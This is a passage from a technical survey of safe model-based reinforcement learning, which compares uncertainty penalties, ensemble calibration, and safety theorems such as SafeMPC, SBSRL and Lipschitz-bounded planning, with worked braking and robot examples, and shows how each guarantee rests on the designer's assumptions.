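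A constraint on the probability of violation is called a *chance constraint*. To apply one to a whole plan, engineers often use Boole's inequality: the total risk is at most the sum of the risks at each step. The total risk of a 30-step plan then stays below 5% if the risk at each step stays below about 0.17%. This bound holds however the steps are correlated, but it can greatly overestimate the risk. Suppose a drone carries a payload of unknown mass and hits something only if the payload is unusually heavy. The same heavy payload causes the failure at every step, so the total risk might be close to 0.17% rather than 5%. As Lew, Bonalli and Pavone (2023) point out in *Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation*, using shorter time steps makes the problem worse, because each step is allowed less risk, and eventually no plan may satisfy the constraint.

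Model errors also tend to persist from step to step, and RAZER's particles don't reflect this well because they switch networks at random. Suppose half the networks predict a braking deceleration of 5.5 m/s² and half predict 6.5 m/s². After 20 steps of 0.1 seconds, a particle that stayed with one network would be 1 m/s away from the average predicted speed. A particle that switches at every step typically ends up 0.22 m/s away, because its errors partly cancel. The real car's brakes don't change between steps, so the model's error doesn't cancel, and the fitted Gaussian is too narrow.

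Lew and colleagues avoid both problems by sampling complete scenarios. Each of their 50 samples fixes the payload's mass, the shapes of the obstacles and the gusts of wind for the entire flight. Their planner scores each scenario at its worst moment, with a positive number if the drone hits something and a negative number if it doesn't. It then requires the average score over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes to be at most zero. If more than a fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes were collisions, that average would be positive, so the requirement limits the probability of collision to $\alpha$. The average also depends on how deep the collisions are, which a plain chance constraint ignores. With a finite number of samples, the limit holds only approximately.

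In simulated drone flights, they compared this method with a planner that uses Gaussian approximations and Boole's inequality. The table shows medians over 30 runs.

| Permitted risk | Violations, sampled scenarios | Violations, Gaussian and Boole | Control effort, sampled scenarios | Control effort, Gaussian and Boole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.1% | 1.3% | 76.6 | 69.9 |
| 10% | 5.6% | 2.3% | 54.0 | 61.8 |
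| 20% | 8.4% | 3.9% | 48.3 | 54.5 |
| 30% | 11.7% | 6.0% | 46.0 | 50.7 |

A planner that ignored uncertainty collided in 73.8% of cases. Lew and colleagues call the Gaussian planner overly conservative, which fits the results at 10% and above, where it used more effort, but at 5% it was safer and used less effort. Both planners were given the true distributions of the payload, obstacles and wind, whereas a planner with a learned model has to estimate them.

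### What the RAZER experiments tested

Vlastelica and colleagues used learned models in only two of their four test environments.

In the maze with the windy bridge, an agent planning without the penalty on aleatoric uncertainty sometimes tried the bridge, and it reached the goal in 58% of runs. With the penalty and the same learned model, it reached the goal in up to 96% of runs. If the penalty was too large, the agent hardly moved.

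They also tested the probability threshold with learned models, using HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with random noise in its actions at high speed. The robot had to stay below a virtual ceiling, and RAZER broke this rule less often than Chua and colleagues' planner.

A smaller $\delta$ makes RAZER more cautious, because its formula penalises only steps whose risk exceeds $\delta$. The caption for these results suggests the opposite, associating rare violations with "increasing δ". However, the labels in Vlastelica and colleagues' figures support the formula. They run from 0.05 to 1.0, with 1.0 marked as Chua and colleagues' planner, and the penalty never applies at that setting because no probability exceeds 1.

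The other two environments used noisy copies of the true simulator in place of learned networks. In one, Solo8, a four-legged robot, had to lean towards a target without entering a box-shaped zone around a fragile object. With RAZER, it almost always stayed out of the zone but followed the target less accurately. In the other, a robot arm had to move a box while noise disturbed its gripper. With RAZER, the arm slid the box along the table, lifted it only where there was no noise, and dropped it in fewer than 20% of runs.

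The Solo8 result shows that the threshold can work when the model is correct except for random noise. The evidence that it works with a learned model comes from one simulated robot.

### Seeking and avoiding the same uncertainty

An exploring agent seeks out epistemic uncertainty because data from unfamiliar states improves its model, while a cautious agent avoids it because the model may be wrong there. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes both approaches, with ensemble disagreement as the measure of uncertainty. The exploration method Plan2Explore uses disagreement as a reward, while other methods subtract it from the reward.

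RAZER rewards and penalizes disagreement between networks in the same sum. Disagreement adds a bonus in step 7, but it also spreads the particles out, which raises the estimated risk in step 6. In the bridge maze, the planner without the bonus found one route and then stopped exploring, while the one with the bonus visited much more of the maze.

Safety comes first only if $w_S$ outweighs the reward and bonus that a dangerous plan could gain. Vlastelica and colleagues use a large penalty. They mention Wen and Topcu's ranking as an alternative, under which the bonus would only help choose among safe plans.

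Putting safety first can prevent learning. The car on the wet road in the previous section avoided braking because its log contained no braking there, and the log will contain none as long as the car avoids braking. The car can collect the missing data by testing its brakes where a wrong prediction does no harm. At 2 m/s and 10 metres from the wall, for example, even a deceleration of 0.5 m/s² would stop it within 4 metres. The new data makes its predictions more certain at that speed and perhaps at slightly higher speeds, where it can test again.

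When a system offers no such harmless experiment, the designer has to supply data from elsewhere or accept more risk. The approach also needs a model with reliable uncertainty estimates. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) notes that without a calibrated model, epistemic uncertainty "does not provably guide exploration". RAZER's experiments show little about how exploration and safety interact, because Vlastelica and colleagues report the bonus in the maze and the safety threshold on the other robots.

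### Adjusting caution from observed costs

A designer who fixes $\delta$ in advance has to guess how much caution the model needs. Ma, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, adjust it during training. Their method, CAP, uses the cost budget $d$ of a constrained Markov decision process and requires

$$\mathbb E\Bigl[\sum_t\gamma^t\bigl(c(s_t,a_t)+\kappa\,u(s_t,a_t)\bigr)\Bigr]\le d .$$

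The expectation is over the learned model's predictions. $u$ measures the model's uncertainty, and $\kappa$ sets how much that uncertainty adds to the cost.

The method starts from a theorem. If the surcharge for every action is at least as large as the effect of the model's error on future cost, a policy that meets the budget in the model also meets it in reality. When the numbers of states $|\mathcal S|$ and actions $|\mathcal A|$ are finite, Ma and colleagues give a surcharge that achieves this with probability at least $1-\eta$. It is $\gamma\beta\,u$, where $\beta$ limits the total future cost and

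$$u(s,a)=\sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal S|}{8\,n(s,a)}\ln\frac{4|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|}{\eta}} .$$

Here $n(s,a)$ is how often the system has tried action $a$ in state $s$. Four times as much data halves the surcharge.

In practice the formula is much too cautious. Take a grid of 64 cells with four actions, costs between 0 and 1, $\gamma=0.99$, $\beta=100$ and $\eta=0.05$. After 100 tries of an action, its surcharge is still about 88, although a real step costs at most 1. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that no policy may meet the budget under such a surcharge. They therefore use $\kappa/\sqrt{n}$ instead and update $\kappa$ after each episode by

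$$\kappa\leftarrow\max\bigl(0,\ \kappa+\alpha\,(J-d)\bigr),$$

where $J$ is the cost that the system actually incurred. Suppose the budget is 10, $\kappa$ is 0.5 and $\alpha$ is 0.01. An episode that costs 30 raises $\kappa$ to 0.7, and if the next one costs 6, $\kappa$ drops to 0.66.

The adaptive version loses the theorem's guarantee because it becomes more cautious only after an episode has gone over budget. If the budget is zero, $\kappa$ can never decrease, since an episode's cost cannot be negative.

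In tests on 100 randomly generated grids, CAP still came close to the best possible policy without ever exceeding the budget. Versions with a fixed $\kappa$ exceeded the budget on some grids and were too cautious on others.

For HalfCheetah, Ma and colleagues limited the robot's speed with a budget of 152. CAP plans with constrained CEM and an ensemble, while PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS are model-free. The return and cost are averages over the last ten episodes.

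| Method | Training steps | Return | Cost | Episodes over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAP | 100,000 | 1,456 | 144.3 | 1.7 of 100 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1,000,000 | 1,437 | 150.7 | 108 of 1,000 |
| FOCOPS | 1,000,000 | 1,591 | 160.2 | 202.8 of 1,000 |

In a racing game played from images, where the car must never skid, CAP broke this rule in about 93 of its 200 training episodes. FOCOPS had 172 violations in the same number of episodes and a lower return. PPO-Lagrangian had 101, but it barely learned to drive.

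On HalfCheetah, CAP's $u$ is the largest standard deviation that any of the networks outputs. Ma and colleagues intend it to capture epistemic uncertainty, but RAZER uses the same kind of output to estimate aleatoric uncertainty. With this $u$, a planner would keep avoiding a windy bridge even after thousands of crossings. For images, CAP uses disagreement between networks instead.

### When all the networks are wrong in the same way

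Disagreement between the networks can't reveal an error they all share. Suppose the car's planner uses five networks, all trained on the log from the day the tyres were fresh. They predict decelerations of 5.5, 5.7, 6.0, 6.2 and 6.6 m/s², while the true value is still 5.

As before, a planner that trusts the average of 6 m/s² hits the wall at 4.1 m/s. Planning for the worst network, as the robust cross-entropy method does with its constraint, means braking $100/11\approx 9.09$ metres from the wall. The car needs 10 metres, so it hits the wall at

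$$\sqrt{10^2-2\cdot5\cdot9.09}\approx 3.0\ \text{m/s}.$$

A Gaussian fitted to the five values has a standard deviation of 0.38 m/s² and extends beyond them. At $\delta=1\%$, the planner prepares for a deceleration of 5.1 m/s² and hits the wall at 1.4 m/s. At $\delta=0.1\%$, it prepares for 4.8 m/s² and stops in time, but only because the networks' predictions happened to differ enough. If the predictions had all been between 5.9 and 6.1 m/s², neither threshold would have prevented the crash.

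An engineer who knows that the brakes always deliver between 4 and 7 m/s² can do better by planning for 4 m/s². The car then starts braking 12.5 metres from the wall, which is 2.5 metres earlier than necessary but safe. This bound doesn't depend on the log, so it holds even if the car had fresh tyres when the log was recorded.

In *Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization*, Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner (2021) say they use disagreement as a substitute for the true error, which they can't measure. They train a policy on a mixture of real and simulated data and limit the average disagreement in it. If the average disagreement in the simulated data is 0.5 and the limit is 0.2, at least 60% of the mixture has to be real. In simulated walking tasks, their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer real samples than model-free methods and met the constraints about as well.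 But if the networks agree on a wrong prediction, the method doesn't add real data to correct it.

### How well disagreement tracks real error

Recent tests suggest that disagreement is better at ranking a model's errors than at measuring their size. In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) examined a published four-legged-robot world model that penalises disagreement between five networks. Over rollouts of 100 steps, the rank correlation between disagreement and actual error was 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. But only 4.6% of the true values were within one standard deviation of the prediction, compared with 68% for a calibrated Gaussian. If the errors were Gaussian, the stated standard deviation would be about 17 times too small.

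Singh identifies two causes in the model's design. The five networks share most of their structure, so they can disagree only about information that the shared part provides. The program also feeds their average prediction back to all five at every step, so their disagreement cannot grow along the rollout. When Singh let each network continue from its own predictions, coverage rose to 33%.

Even at 33%, the stated standard deviation would be about 2.3 times too small. For the robot under the ceiling, a stated risk of 2.3% would then mean a real risk of about 20%. A method like CAP can partly compensate with a larger $\kappa$, which corrects uncertainty estimates that are too small by a constant factor. RAZER has no such correction, since it applies its threshold to the stated probability as if it were the real one.

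Singh also tried multiplying the standard deviations by a factor fitted on other recorded data, with a separate factor for each rollout length. This restored the correct share of values within one standard deviation but not within two. A threshold of 1% depends on values more than two standard deviations away, which is where the correction failed. (Conformal prediction, a related way to set margins from held-out errors, adds a formal guarantee under certain assumptions.)

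The study covers one robot, one gait and one dataset, and Singh did not train a policy. The robot's actions came from recordings. A planner's search selects for the model's mistakes, so the errors in its chosen plans may be larger than those in the study.

The ranking may not be reliable in unfamiliar situations either. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, finds that disagreement ranks errors well only near the training data, but a cautious planner needs the ranking most away from that data. Adding a measure of how close a situation is to the training data made the ranking worse in both tests on new kinds of data.

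*Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) reports that getting varied predictions from an ensemble seems harder when the models are large. The computation required also grows in proportion to the number of models, so a designer with a large world model may have to work with only a few, and those few may tend to agree.

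## What the safety theorems prove and assume

Disagreement between networks can rank a model's errors, but it doesn't limit their size. A proof of safety needs such a limit, and the designer has to supply it. Safety theorems for learned models therefore prove that a method keeps the system safe, in some stated sense, if the designer's assumptions about the system are true. The assumptions and the sense of "safe" both differ a good deal from one theorem to the next.

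### Confidence regions along a plan

*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) introduced SafeMPC, a planner with a proof that it rarely or never breaks its constraints. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2019) relaxed some of the assumptions and added a learning task.

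They write the true dynamics as $f=h+g$, where $h$ is a rough model that the designer already has and $g$ is its unknown error. A Gaussian process (GP) learns $g$ from data. The designer must also know a number $B_g$ that limits the *norm* of $g$, a measure of how large and how irregular a function is when judged by the chosen kernel. A small, smooth error has a small norm, and an error with a sudden jump has an infinite one under any kernel the theorem allows. Given $B_g$, it holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ that

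$$|g_j(z)-\mu_j(z)|\le\beta\,\sigma_j(z),\qquad \beta=B_g+4\lambda\sqrt{\gamma+1+\ln(1/\delta)},$$

for every input $z$, every state variable $j$ and every moment of operation at once. Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the GP's mean and standard deviation, $\lambda$ limits the measurement noise, and $\gamma$ is the most that the number of observations so far could reveal about $g$. For $B_g=1$, $\lambda=0.25$, $\gamma=10$ and $\delta=0.05$, $\beta$ is about 4.7.

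The planner uses this bound as follows.

1. It starts from the measured state and calculates an ellipsoid that must contain the next state.
2. It calculates a second ellipsoid that must contain every state reachable from anywhere in the first, and continues to the end of the plan. Each ellipsoid allows for $\beta\sigma$ and for how much $h$ and $g$ can vary across the previous ellipsoid.
3. It accepts the plan only if every ellipsoid lies entirely within the constraints and the last one lies in a terminal safe set.
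4. If it finds no acceptable plan, it continues with the last accepted one and then hands over to the terminal set's known controller.

Suppose a cart moves along a track, and $h$ predicts that its new position is the old position plus the commanded step. Let $\sigma$ be 5 centimetres everywhere and $\beta$ be 2, and let the unknown error change by at most 0.2 metres per metre of change in position or command. In one dimension the ellipsoid is an interval, and its half-width $w$ grows by

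$$w_{t+1}=w_t+\beta\sigma+0.2\,w_t .$$

If the initial measurement is exact, the half-widths after steps one to five are 0.10, 0.22, 0.36, 0.54 and 0.74 metres. If the track ends at 5 metres, the fifth planned position can be at most 4.26 metres. A feedback rule that corrects half of each deviation reduces the half-width after five steps to 0.29 metres.

The theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the system satisfies its constraints at every step, however long it runs. This is much stronger than a limit on the risk per step, because that risk adds up over time. The proof uses the recursive-feasibility induction, with regions in place of exact states.

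None of these guarantees holds if the bound $B_g$ is false. For the car approaching the wall, suppose the kernel is scaled so that a norm of at most $B_g$ implies an error of at most $B_g$ m/s² everywhere. An engineer who sets $B_g=0.5$ subtracts that from the predicted 6 m/s² and assumes that the brakes deliver at least 5.5, but they deliver only 5. The car then hits the wall at 3.0 m/s, just as it did when its planner prepared for the worst of five networks. The stored plan doesn't prevent the crash, because the planner checked it using the same false bound.

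Engineers can't simply look up $B_g$. They may know that the brakes always deliver between 4 and 7 m/s² of deceleration, but this range limits only the size of the error. An error within those limits can have a far larger norm if it fluctuates rapidly with speed than if it is constant.

The theorem also requires the system to be deterministic, which rules out disturbances such as random gusts of wind. The planner must know the current state exactly, although Koller and colleagues describe how to extend the proof to noisy state measurements. The 2018 version also requires the safe controller to keep the real system inside the terminal set, while the 2019 version lets the system leave that set as long as it satisfies the constraints.

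### What the SafeMPC experiments show

Koller and colleagues tested SafeMPC on a simulated cart that has to balance a pole while driving to a goal near the end of its rail. At each step the program makes two plans that begin with the same action. A short safety plan returns the system to the terminal set, and the program uses a longer performance plan to estimate which action is best for the task.

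They prefer planning for safety and reward together to filtering the actions of a learner that ignores the constraints. In their example, a robot at position 0 can move one step left, stay, or move one step right. The left position is forbidden but earns 2, and the right position earns 1. The learner proposes to go left, and a filter that picks the closest safe action keeps the robot at 0 forever. Planning for both together would move it right.

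The comparison planner used chance constraints and had no terminal set or fallback. The table gives the share of runs that failed and the average task cost in the final episode of successful runs.

| Steps in the performance plan | Failures, comparison planner | Failures, SafeMPC | Cost, comparison planner | Cost, SafeMPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.5% | 0% | 282 | over 1,000 |
| 10 | 10.4% | 0% | 164 | 661 |
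| 15 | 18.7% | 0% | 153 | 163 |

With the longest plan, SafeMPC's safety constraints reduced its performance very little. Each percentage seems to cover 48 runs (eight episodes, repeated six times), and no failures in 48 runs is still compatible with a true failure rate of about 6%. Many of the comparison planner's failures probably happened because it had no fallback, since Koller and colleagues say that with the longest plan it failed when it couldn't find a feasible plan and had nothing to fall back on.

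The theorem doesn't cover these runs. The researchers fixed $\beta$ at 2 because the theoretical value can be too conservative. In the cart example, raising $\beta$ from 2 to 4.7 would widen the interval after five steps from 0.74 to about 1.76 metres. They also designed the safe controller from the true equations of the simulated system, which a designer with a real robot wouldn't have.

Wider regions restrict exploration even when the proof holds. In a separate test, SafeMPC explored the motion of a pendulum and had to be able to return to the terminal set at any time. It learned most with a four-step return plan. With one step it could barely leave the terminal set, and with five the final region was at first too large to allow much exploration.

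### Checking a policy on many sampled models

Vignola and colleagues prove a different kind of guarantee for their method, Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning (SBSRL). SBSRL learns a policy over many episodes, and the system may be random. The designer has to supply

- a prior mean $\mu$, the best guess at the dynamics before learning, for instance from a simulator or earlier data;
- a kernel $k$ and a bound $B$ on the norm of the difference between the true dynamics and $\mu$, for each state variable;
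- the size $\sigma_w$ of the system's noise, which must be Gaussian;
- enough knowledge to ensure an initial safe policy, one whose expected cost stays below the budget $d$ by some margin $\Delta$ under *every* dynamics function that $\mu$, $k$ and $B$ allow at the start.

The last requirement can conflict with the second. A designer might choose a large $B$ to be sure that it covers the truth, but the allowed functions may then include some under which every policy is too dangerous, in which case the method can't start.

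A confidence lemma like the one for SafeMPC shows that the true dynamics stay within $\beta_n$ standard deviations of the GP's mean after $n$ episodes, with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here

$$\beta_n=B+\sqrt{2\bigl(\gamma_{nT}+1+\ln(d_x/\delta)\bigr)},$$

where $T$ is the number of steps per episode, $d_x$ is the number of state variables and $\gamma_{nT}$ has the same meaning as $\gamma$ above. Ideally, the program would check a policy against every function within these limits, but there are infinitely many. SBSRL checks a finite number instead.

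1. Before learning, it draws $M$ complete dynamics functions at random from the GP.
2. After each episode, it updates the confidence limits and clips every sampled function to them.
3. It looks for the policy with the highest reward under the GP's mean, subject to an expected cost of at most $d-\Delta_\zeta$ on *each* of the $M$ functions.
4. It also requires the policy to visit states where the total predicted uncertainty exceeds a threshold. If no safe policy does so, it stops exploring and returns the safe policy with the highest reward.

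Step 4 replaces the exploration bonus that planners such as RAZER add to the reward. The requirement has no effect when the most rewarding policy already collects enough information.

The safety proof needs only one of the $M$ functions to be close to the truth. With enough samples, at least one is within $\zeta$ of the true dynamics at every input, with probability at least $1-\delta$. Clipping can't move it further away as long as the confidence limits contain the truth. Two dynamics functions that differ by at most $\zeta$ in each variable give a policy expected costs that differ by at most

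$$\Delta_\zeta=\zeta\sqrt{d_x}\,\frac{T^2C_{\max}}{\sigma_w},$$

where $C_{\max}$ is the highest cost of one step. The policy costs at most $d-\Delta_\zeta$ on the close function, so it costs at most $d$ in reality. Nobody knows which function is the close one, and that is why the policy has to pass on all of them. Two things can go wrong, each with probability at most $\delta$, so the guarantee holds with probability at least $1-2\delta$. For $\delta=0.05$ that is 90%.

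Lew and colleagues' drone planner also samples complete scenarios, but the scenarios must come from the same distribution as reality. Vignola and colleagues treat the true dynamics as one fixed function and need only the norm bound.

### How many samples the proof requires

The number of samples must satisfy

$$M\ \ge\ \frac{\ln\delta}{\ln\bigl(1-e^{-d_x(B^2/2+\phi(\zeta))}\bigr)} .$$

A random function drawn from the GP stays within $\zeta$ of the prior mean everywhere with probability $e^{-\phi(\zeta)}$, where $\phi(\zeta)$ is the *small-ball exponent*. An exponent of 3 means a probability of about 5%. The term $B^2/2$ accounts for the true function differing from the prior mean. For $\phi=3$ and $\delta=0.05$, the formula gives the following numbers.

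| State variables | Samples for B = 1 | Samples for B = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 444 |
| 2 | 3,284 | about 66,000 |
| 3 | about 109,000 | about 9.8 million |
| 4 | about 3.6 million | about 1.5 billion |

The number grows exponentially with the number of variables because one sample has to be right about all of them at once.

An exponent of 3 is also optimistically low. Take four state variables, episodes of 100 steps, costs of at most 1 per step, noise of 0.1 and an initial policy that is under budget by 2. Then $\Delta_\zeta$ is $200{,}000\,\zeta$ and must stay below 2, so $\zeta$ must be below 0.00001. If the GP has a prior standard deviation of 1, the chance that a random function is that close to the prior mean at even one input is about 0.000008. The exponent is therefore at least 11.7, and the proof requires more than $10^{21}$ samples.

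Less noise would make the bound on the number of samples worse, because the proof relies on noise to make two similar models lead to nearly the same distribution of outcomes. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be large. They found in experiments that far fewer samples are enough, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

### What SBSRL achieved in practice

The main GP experiments used 30 samples, on a pendulum and on a cart with a pole. The cart's state has at least four variables. With the values behind the table for $B=1$, the lemma would guarantee only a 0.0025% probability that 30 samples include a close function.

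SBSRL nevertheless stayed within its budget in every episode on both tasks, over five seeds, and came close to the best possible return. A version that checked only the GP's mean prediction exceeded the budget on both. These results are good evidence for checking a policy on several models, but they don't test the theorem, because the program also replaced the constraints with fixed penalties and drew each transition independently instead of sampling whole functions.

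The researchers compared this shortcut with two versions that sampled whole functions. The version closest to the theory, which kept its original samples and clipped them, had no violations either. The version that drew new functions after every episode had small violations on the cart task.

For larger problems, Vignola and colleagues replace the GP with an ensemble of five neural networks. They acknowledge that the theorems don't apply to this version, because nothing ensures that one of the five networks is close to the truth, and the networks have no proven confidence limits. In five simulated tasks, each with 25 runs, this version stayed within budget throughout online training. A similar method without the safety precautions exceeded the budget in some of the tasks. In one task they also tried larger ensembles, which stayed further below the budget and earned slightly less reward.

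The hardware test ran this neural version on the same kind of remote-controlled race car used to test SOOPER. A safe but mediocre policy first collected 25,000 real transitions, about seven minutes of driving at 60 actions per second. SBSRL then trained for 75 episodes with each of three seeds. It earned more reward than the initial policy and stayed within budget, while a version that used only the average of the networks' cost estimates incurred higher costs. The budget was set to allow light contact with the tyres.

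### A guarantee about averages

The probability of $1-2\delta$ in the SBSRL theorem applies to the learning process as a whole. It is the probability that the sampled functions and the data turn out well enough for every policy the program chooses to have an expected cost within budget. Even then, a single episode can go far over budget, as it can under any limit on expected cost.

Costs can't be negative, so limiting the average cost also limits how often an episode can go far over budget. If the budget is 15, at most one episode in ten can be expected to cost 150 or more. A designer who wants the chance of any violation to be below 1% per episode could set the cost of each unsafe step to 1 and the budget to 0.01. However, $\Delta_\zeta$ must then be below 0.01 too, so the sampled functions must be far more accurate and the proof needs many more of them. Even then, a thousand episodes could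 contain about ten with a violation. A budget of zero is impossible because the initial policy must be under budget by a positive margin.

Koller and colleagues reject expected-cost constraints for this reason and instead limit the probability of *ever* breaking a constraint, which they can do because their system is deterministic. Vignola and colleagues allow Gaussian noise, which can in principle move a system to any state, and list constraints on individual states as future work.

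SBSRL is also guaranteed to stop after a finite number of episodes with a policy that is nearly optimal among those it can reach from the initial policy through a continuous series of safe policies. Suppose a car can pass an obstacle safely on the left or on the right, but every policy in between hits it. If the initial policy passes on the left, the theorem doesn't guarantee that SBSRL will find a faster route on the right.

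### Bounding the error with a Lipschitz constant

A designer can avoid the norm of a GP by assuming directly that the model's error changes gradually. Suppose a robot pushes a cup that stands 10 centimetres from the edge of a table. It has tried pushes of strength 1, 2 and 3, always from the same spot, and the cup moved 2, 4 and 6 centimetres. The learned model predicts 2 centimetres per unit of strength, which fits these records exactly, so it predicts 8 centimetres for a push of strength 4. If the error changes by at most 1 centimetre per unit of strength, the cup will move between 7 and 9 centimetres and stay on the table. This limit of 1 is a *Lipschitz constant* of the error.

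Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, apply this idea to whole trajectories. Within a region around the training data, the model $\hat f$ differs from the true dynamics $f$ by at most

$$\epsilon=L\,b+e .$$

Here $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the error, $b$ is the greatest distance from any point in the region to the nearest training point, and $e$ is the largest error on the training points. The planner keeps the robot inside the region and at least $\epsilon$ away from obstacles. It also checks that after every step the robot can correct its deviation in one move. The deviation then never exceeds $\epsilon$, even over a long plan, where SafeMPC's regions can grow.

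The one-move correction requires the true dynamics to be deterministic and at least as many controls as state variables. A robot arm with a separate speed command for each joint has enough controls. The car doesn't, because its state consists of position and speed, and the driver controls only the acceleration.

The main difficulty is that $L$ is unknown. Knuth and colleagues estimate it from data. They draw many batches of random input pairs, calculate how steeply the error changes between the inputs in each pair, and record the steepest value in each batch. They then fit a distribution with an upper limit to these values and use that limit plus a safety margin as $L$. The estimate should be at least as large as the true value with a chosen probability $\rho$. The method needs three such constants, so its guarantee holds with probability $\rho^3$, or about 93% for the $\rho=0.975$ used in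 the experiments.

This probability is exact only as the batches become infinitely large. A statistical test checks whether the fitted distribution is compatible with the data, but passing it doesn't prove the distribution is right. If the dynamics change abruptly in a small area that the random pairs miss, such as where the arm touches a table, the estimate of $L$ can be much too low. The robot may then leave its supposedly safe corridor. In the cup example, the error is zero at all three recorded strengths, so an estimate from those records alone would be $L=0$.

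In a two-dimensional test, the bound $\epsilon$ was 0.215 and the largest deviation in 70 runs was 0.199. A planner without the checks deviated by up to 15.2. For a simulated drone with six state variables and six controls, the bound was 0.134 and the largest deviation was about 0.01. In a test with obstacles, none of 500 different plans led to a collision.

The drone's model needed 9 million training points. With 12 inputs, halving the distance between points takes roughly $2^{12}$, or 4,096, times as many. The proof does not cover collecting those points safely, since the researchers assume they can sample the true dynamics anywhere in the region of interest. Its guarantee applies after learning, whereas SafeMPC and SBSRL are meant to protect the robot during learning as well.

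### Safe action models in symbolic planning

Classical planning programs describe a state as a list of facts that are true or false. An action has preconditions, which must hold before it, and effects, which hold after it. *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models* (Stern and Juba, 2017) considers a planner that has to learn these preconditions and effects from records of successful plans.

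The approach keeps every precondition that the records don't rule out. Suppose two records show a robot opening a door. In both, the robot is at the door, holds the key and has a full battery, but the light is on in one and off in the other. The light's state can't be a precondition, but the other three facts might be, so the learned model requires all three.

Every plan that this model allows will work in the real domain. A true precondition must have held in every successful record, so the learned model includes it, possibly along with some unnecessary ones. If an action makes a fact true, either some record shows the fact changing or the fact was already true before the action in every record. In the second case, the model requires the fact as a precondition, so it correctly predicts that the fact is true afterwards. The planner therefore predicts every state of its plan exactly, so a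 hand-written list of forbidden states would be reliable with this model.

The planner therefore misses some plans that would work. For example, it won't plan to open the door with a half-empty battery, although the real robot could. Stern and Juba show that with enough records the planner can probably solve most new problems, provided that these problems resemble those in the records. In *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models*, Juba, Le and Stern (2021) learn rules with variables, such as "open door $x$", so the planner can apply what it learns from a record of one door to others. This requires fewer records but assumes that all doors follow the same rule.

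The guarantee fails if the real preconditions don't have the assumed form. Suppose a door opens when the robot has a key *or* a guard is present, and the learner has two records of it opening, one with only a key and one with only a guard. Neither fact held in both records, so the learner drops both facts, and the planner will send a robot with no key to an unguarded door. The guarantee also fails if the list of facts is missing a precondition. If the door sometimes jams and no fact describes this, the planner can't require that the door not be jammed.

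### Why no method can do without assumptions

In the cup example, the learned model predicts that a push of strength $u$ moves the cup by $f_1(u)=2u$ centimetres. Another model also fits all the data:

$$f_2(u)=2u+(u-1)(u-2)(u-3).$$

The added term is zero at strengths 1, 2 and 3, so both models reproduce the records exactly. At strength 4, $f_1$ gives 8 centimetres and $f_2$ gives 14. The cup stays on the table if $f_1$ is true and falls off if $f_2$ is true.

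A learning program whose decisions depend only on the data makes the same decision in both cases, because it has received the same data. If it tries strength 4 when $f_1$ is true, it also tries it when $f_2$ is true, and breaks the cup. A program guaranteed to be safe in both cases must therefore never try strength 4. Choosing at random doesn't help, because the program would pick strength 4 with the same probability in both cases.

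The argument applies to every untried action, including the first. Koller and colleagues make the same point about model error, which they say is generally impossible to estimate reliably if it can be an arbitrary function.

Experimenting in small steps is safe only if the designer already knows that small changes in the action have small effects, which is a Lipschitz assumption. The robot could try strength 3.1, where $f_2$ predicts 6.4 centimetres instead of 6.2, and stop when it notices the discrepancy. But a third model could match $f_1$ up to 3.05 and predict that the cup falls off the table at 3.1.

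To learn safely, a program therefore needs a safe first action and a rule that connects what it has tried to what it hasn't. Without the first action, it has no data to apply the rule to. If it lacks the rule, it can only repeat the first action, and even that is safe only if the system doesn't change, whereas a car's tyres, for example, wear out. SafeMPC gets the first action from its safe controller and the rule from the norm bound. The symbolic learner gets its first data from other people's successful plans and never tries an action that the records don't support.

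The argument doesn't show that an untried action is likely to be harmful. A designer may have good reason to think that $f_1$ is far more plausible than $f_2$ and accept the remaining risk. But that reason can't come from these records, since they fit both models equally well. Shields that limit the probability of breaking a temporal rule also depend on the designer's assumptions about the system's transition probabilities.

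Further data can sometimes show that an assumption is false. If the cup moves 14 centimetres, the designer learns that a Lipschitz constant of 1 was wrong, but only after the cup has fallen to the floor.

| Method | Guarantee | Main assumptions | Consequence if they are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeMPC, by Koller and colleagues | With probability at least 1 − δ, the system never breaks a constraint | Known norm bound on the model's error; deterministic system; working safe controller and terminal set | The true state can leave the predicted regions, and the stored plan or safe controller can fail too |
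| SBSRL with a GP, by Vignola and colleagues | With probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy's *expected* cost is within budget | Known prior mean, kernel, norm bound and Gaussian noise; initial safe policy; enough sampled functions | No sampled function may be close to the truth, so a policy can pass every check and exceed the budget |
| SBSRL with neural networks, by Vignola and colleagues | None proven | At least one network predicts costs well enough | The policy can exceed the budget |
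| Lipschitz planning, by Knuth and colleagues | With probability of about ρ³, the robot stays within ε of its plan and avoids obstacles | Three estimated constants are high enough; deterministic system; at least as many controls as state variables | The robot can deviate by more than ε and collide |
| Safe action models, by Stern and Juba | Every plan works as predicted, but the planner misses some plans | Complete list of facts; deterministic actions; preconditions joined only by "and" | An action can fail or have an unpredicted effect |

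## Checking temporal rules before each action

The safety theorems above cover rules about single states or about costs added up over a run, but many everyday rules concern the order of events, such as "never enter the junction before the light has turned green".

A set of forbidden states can't express this rule. Suppose a state consists only of the car's position and the light's current colour. One car enters on green, and the light turns red while it is crossing. Another car enters on red. Both are now in the junction under a red light, so they are in the same state, but only the second car broke the rule. A planner can't forbid this state without rejecting lawful crossings, or permit it without accepting unlawful ones. The state must also record whether the light has been green.

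### From a rule to an automaton

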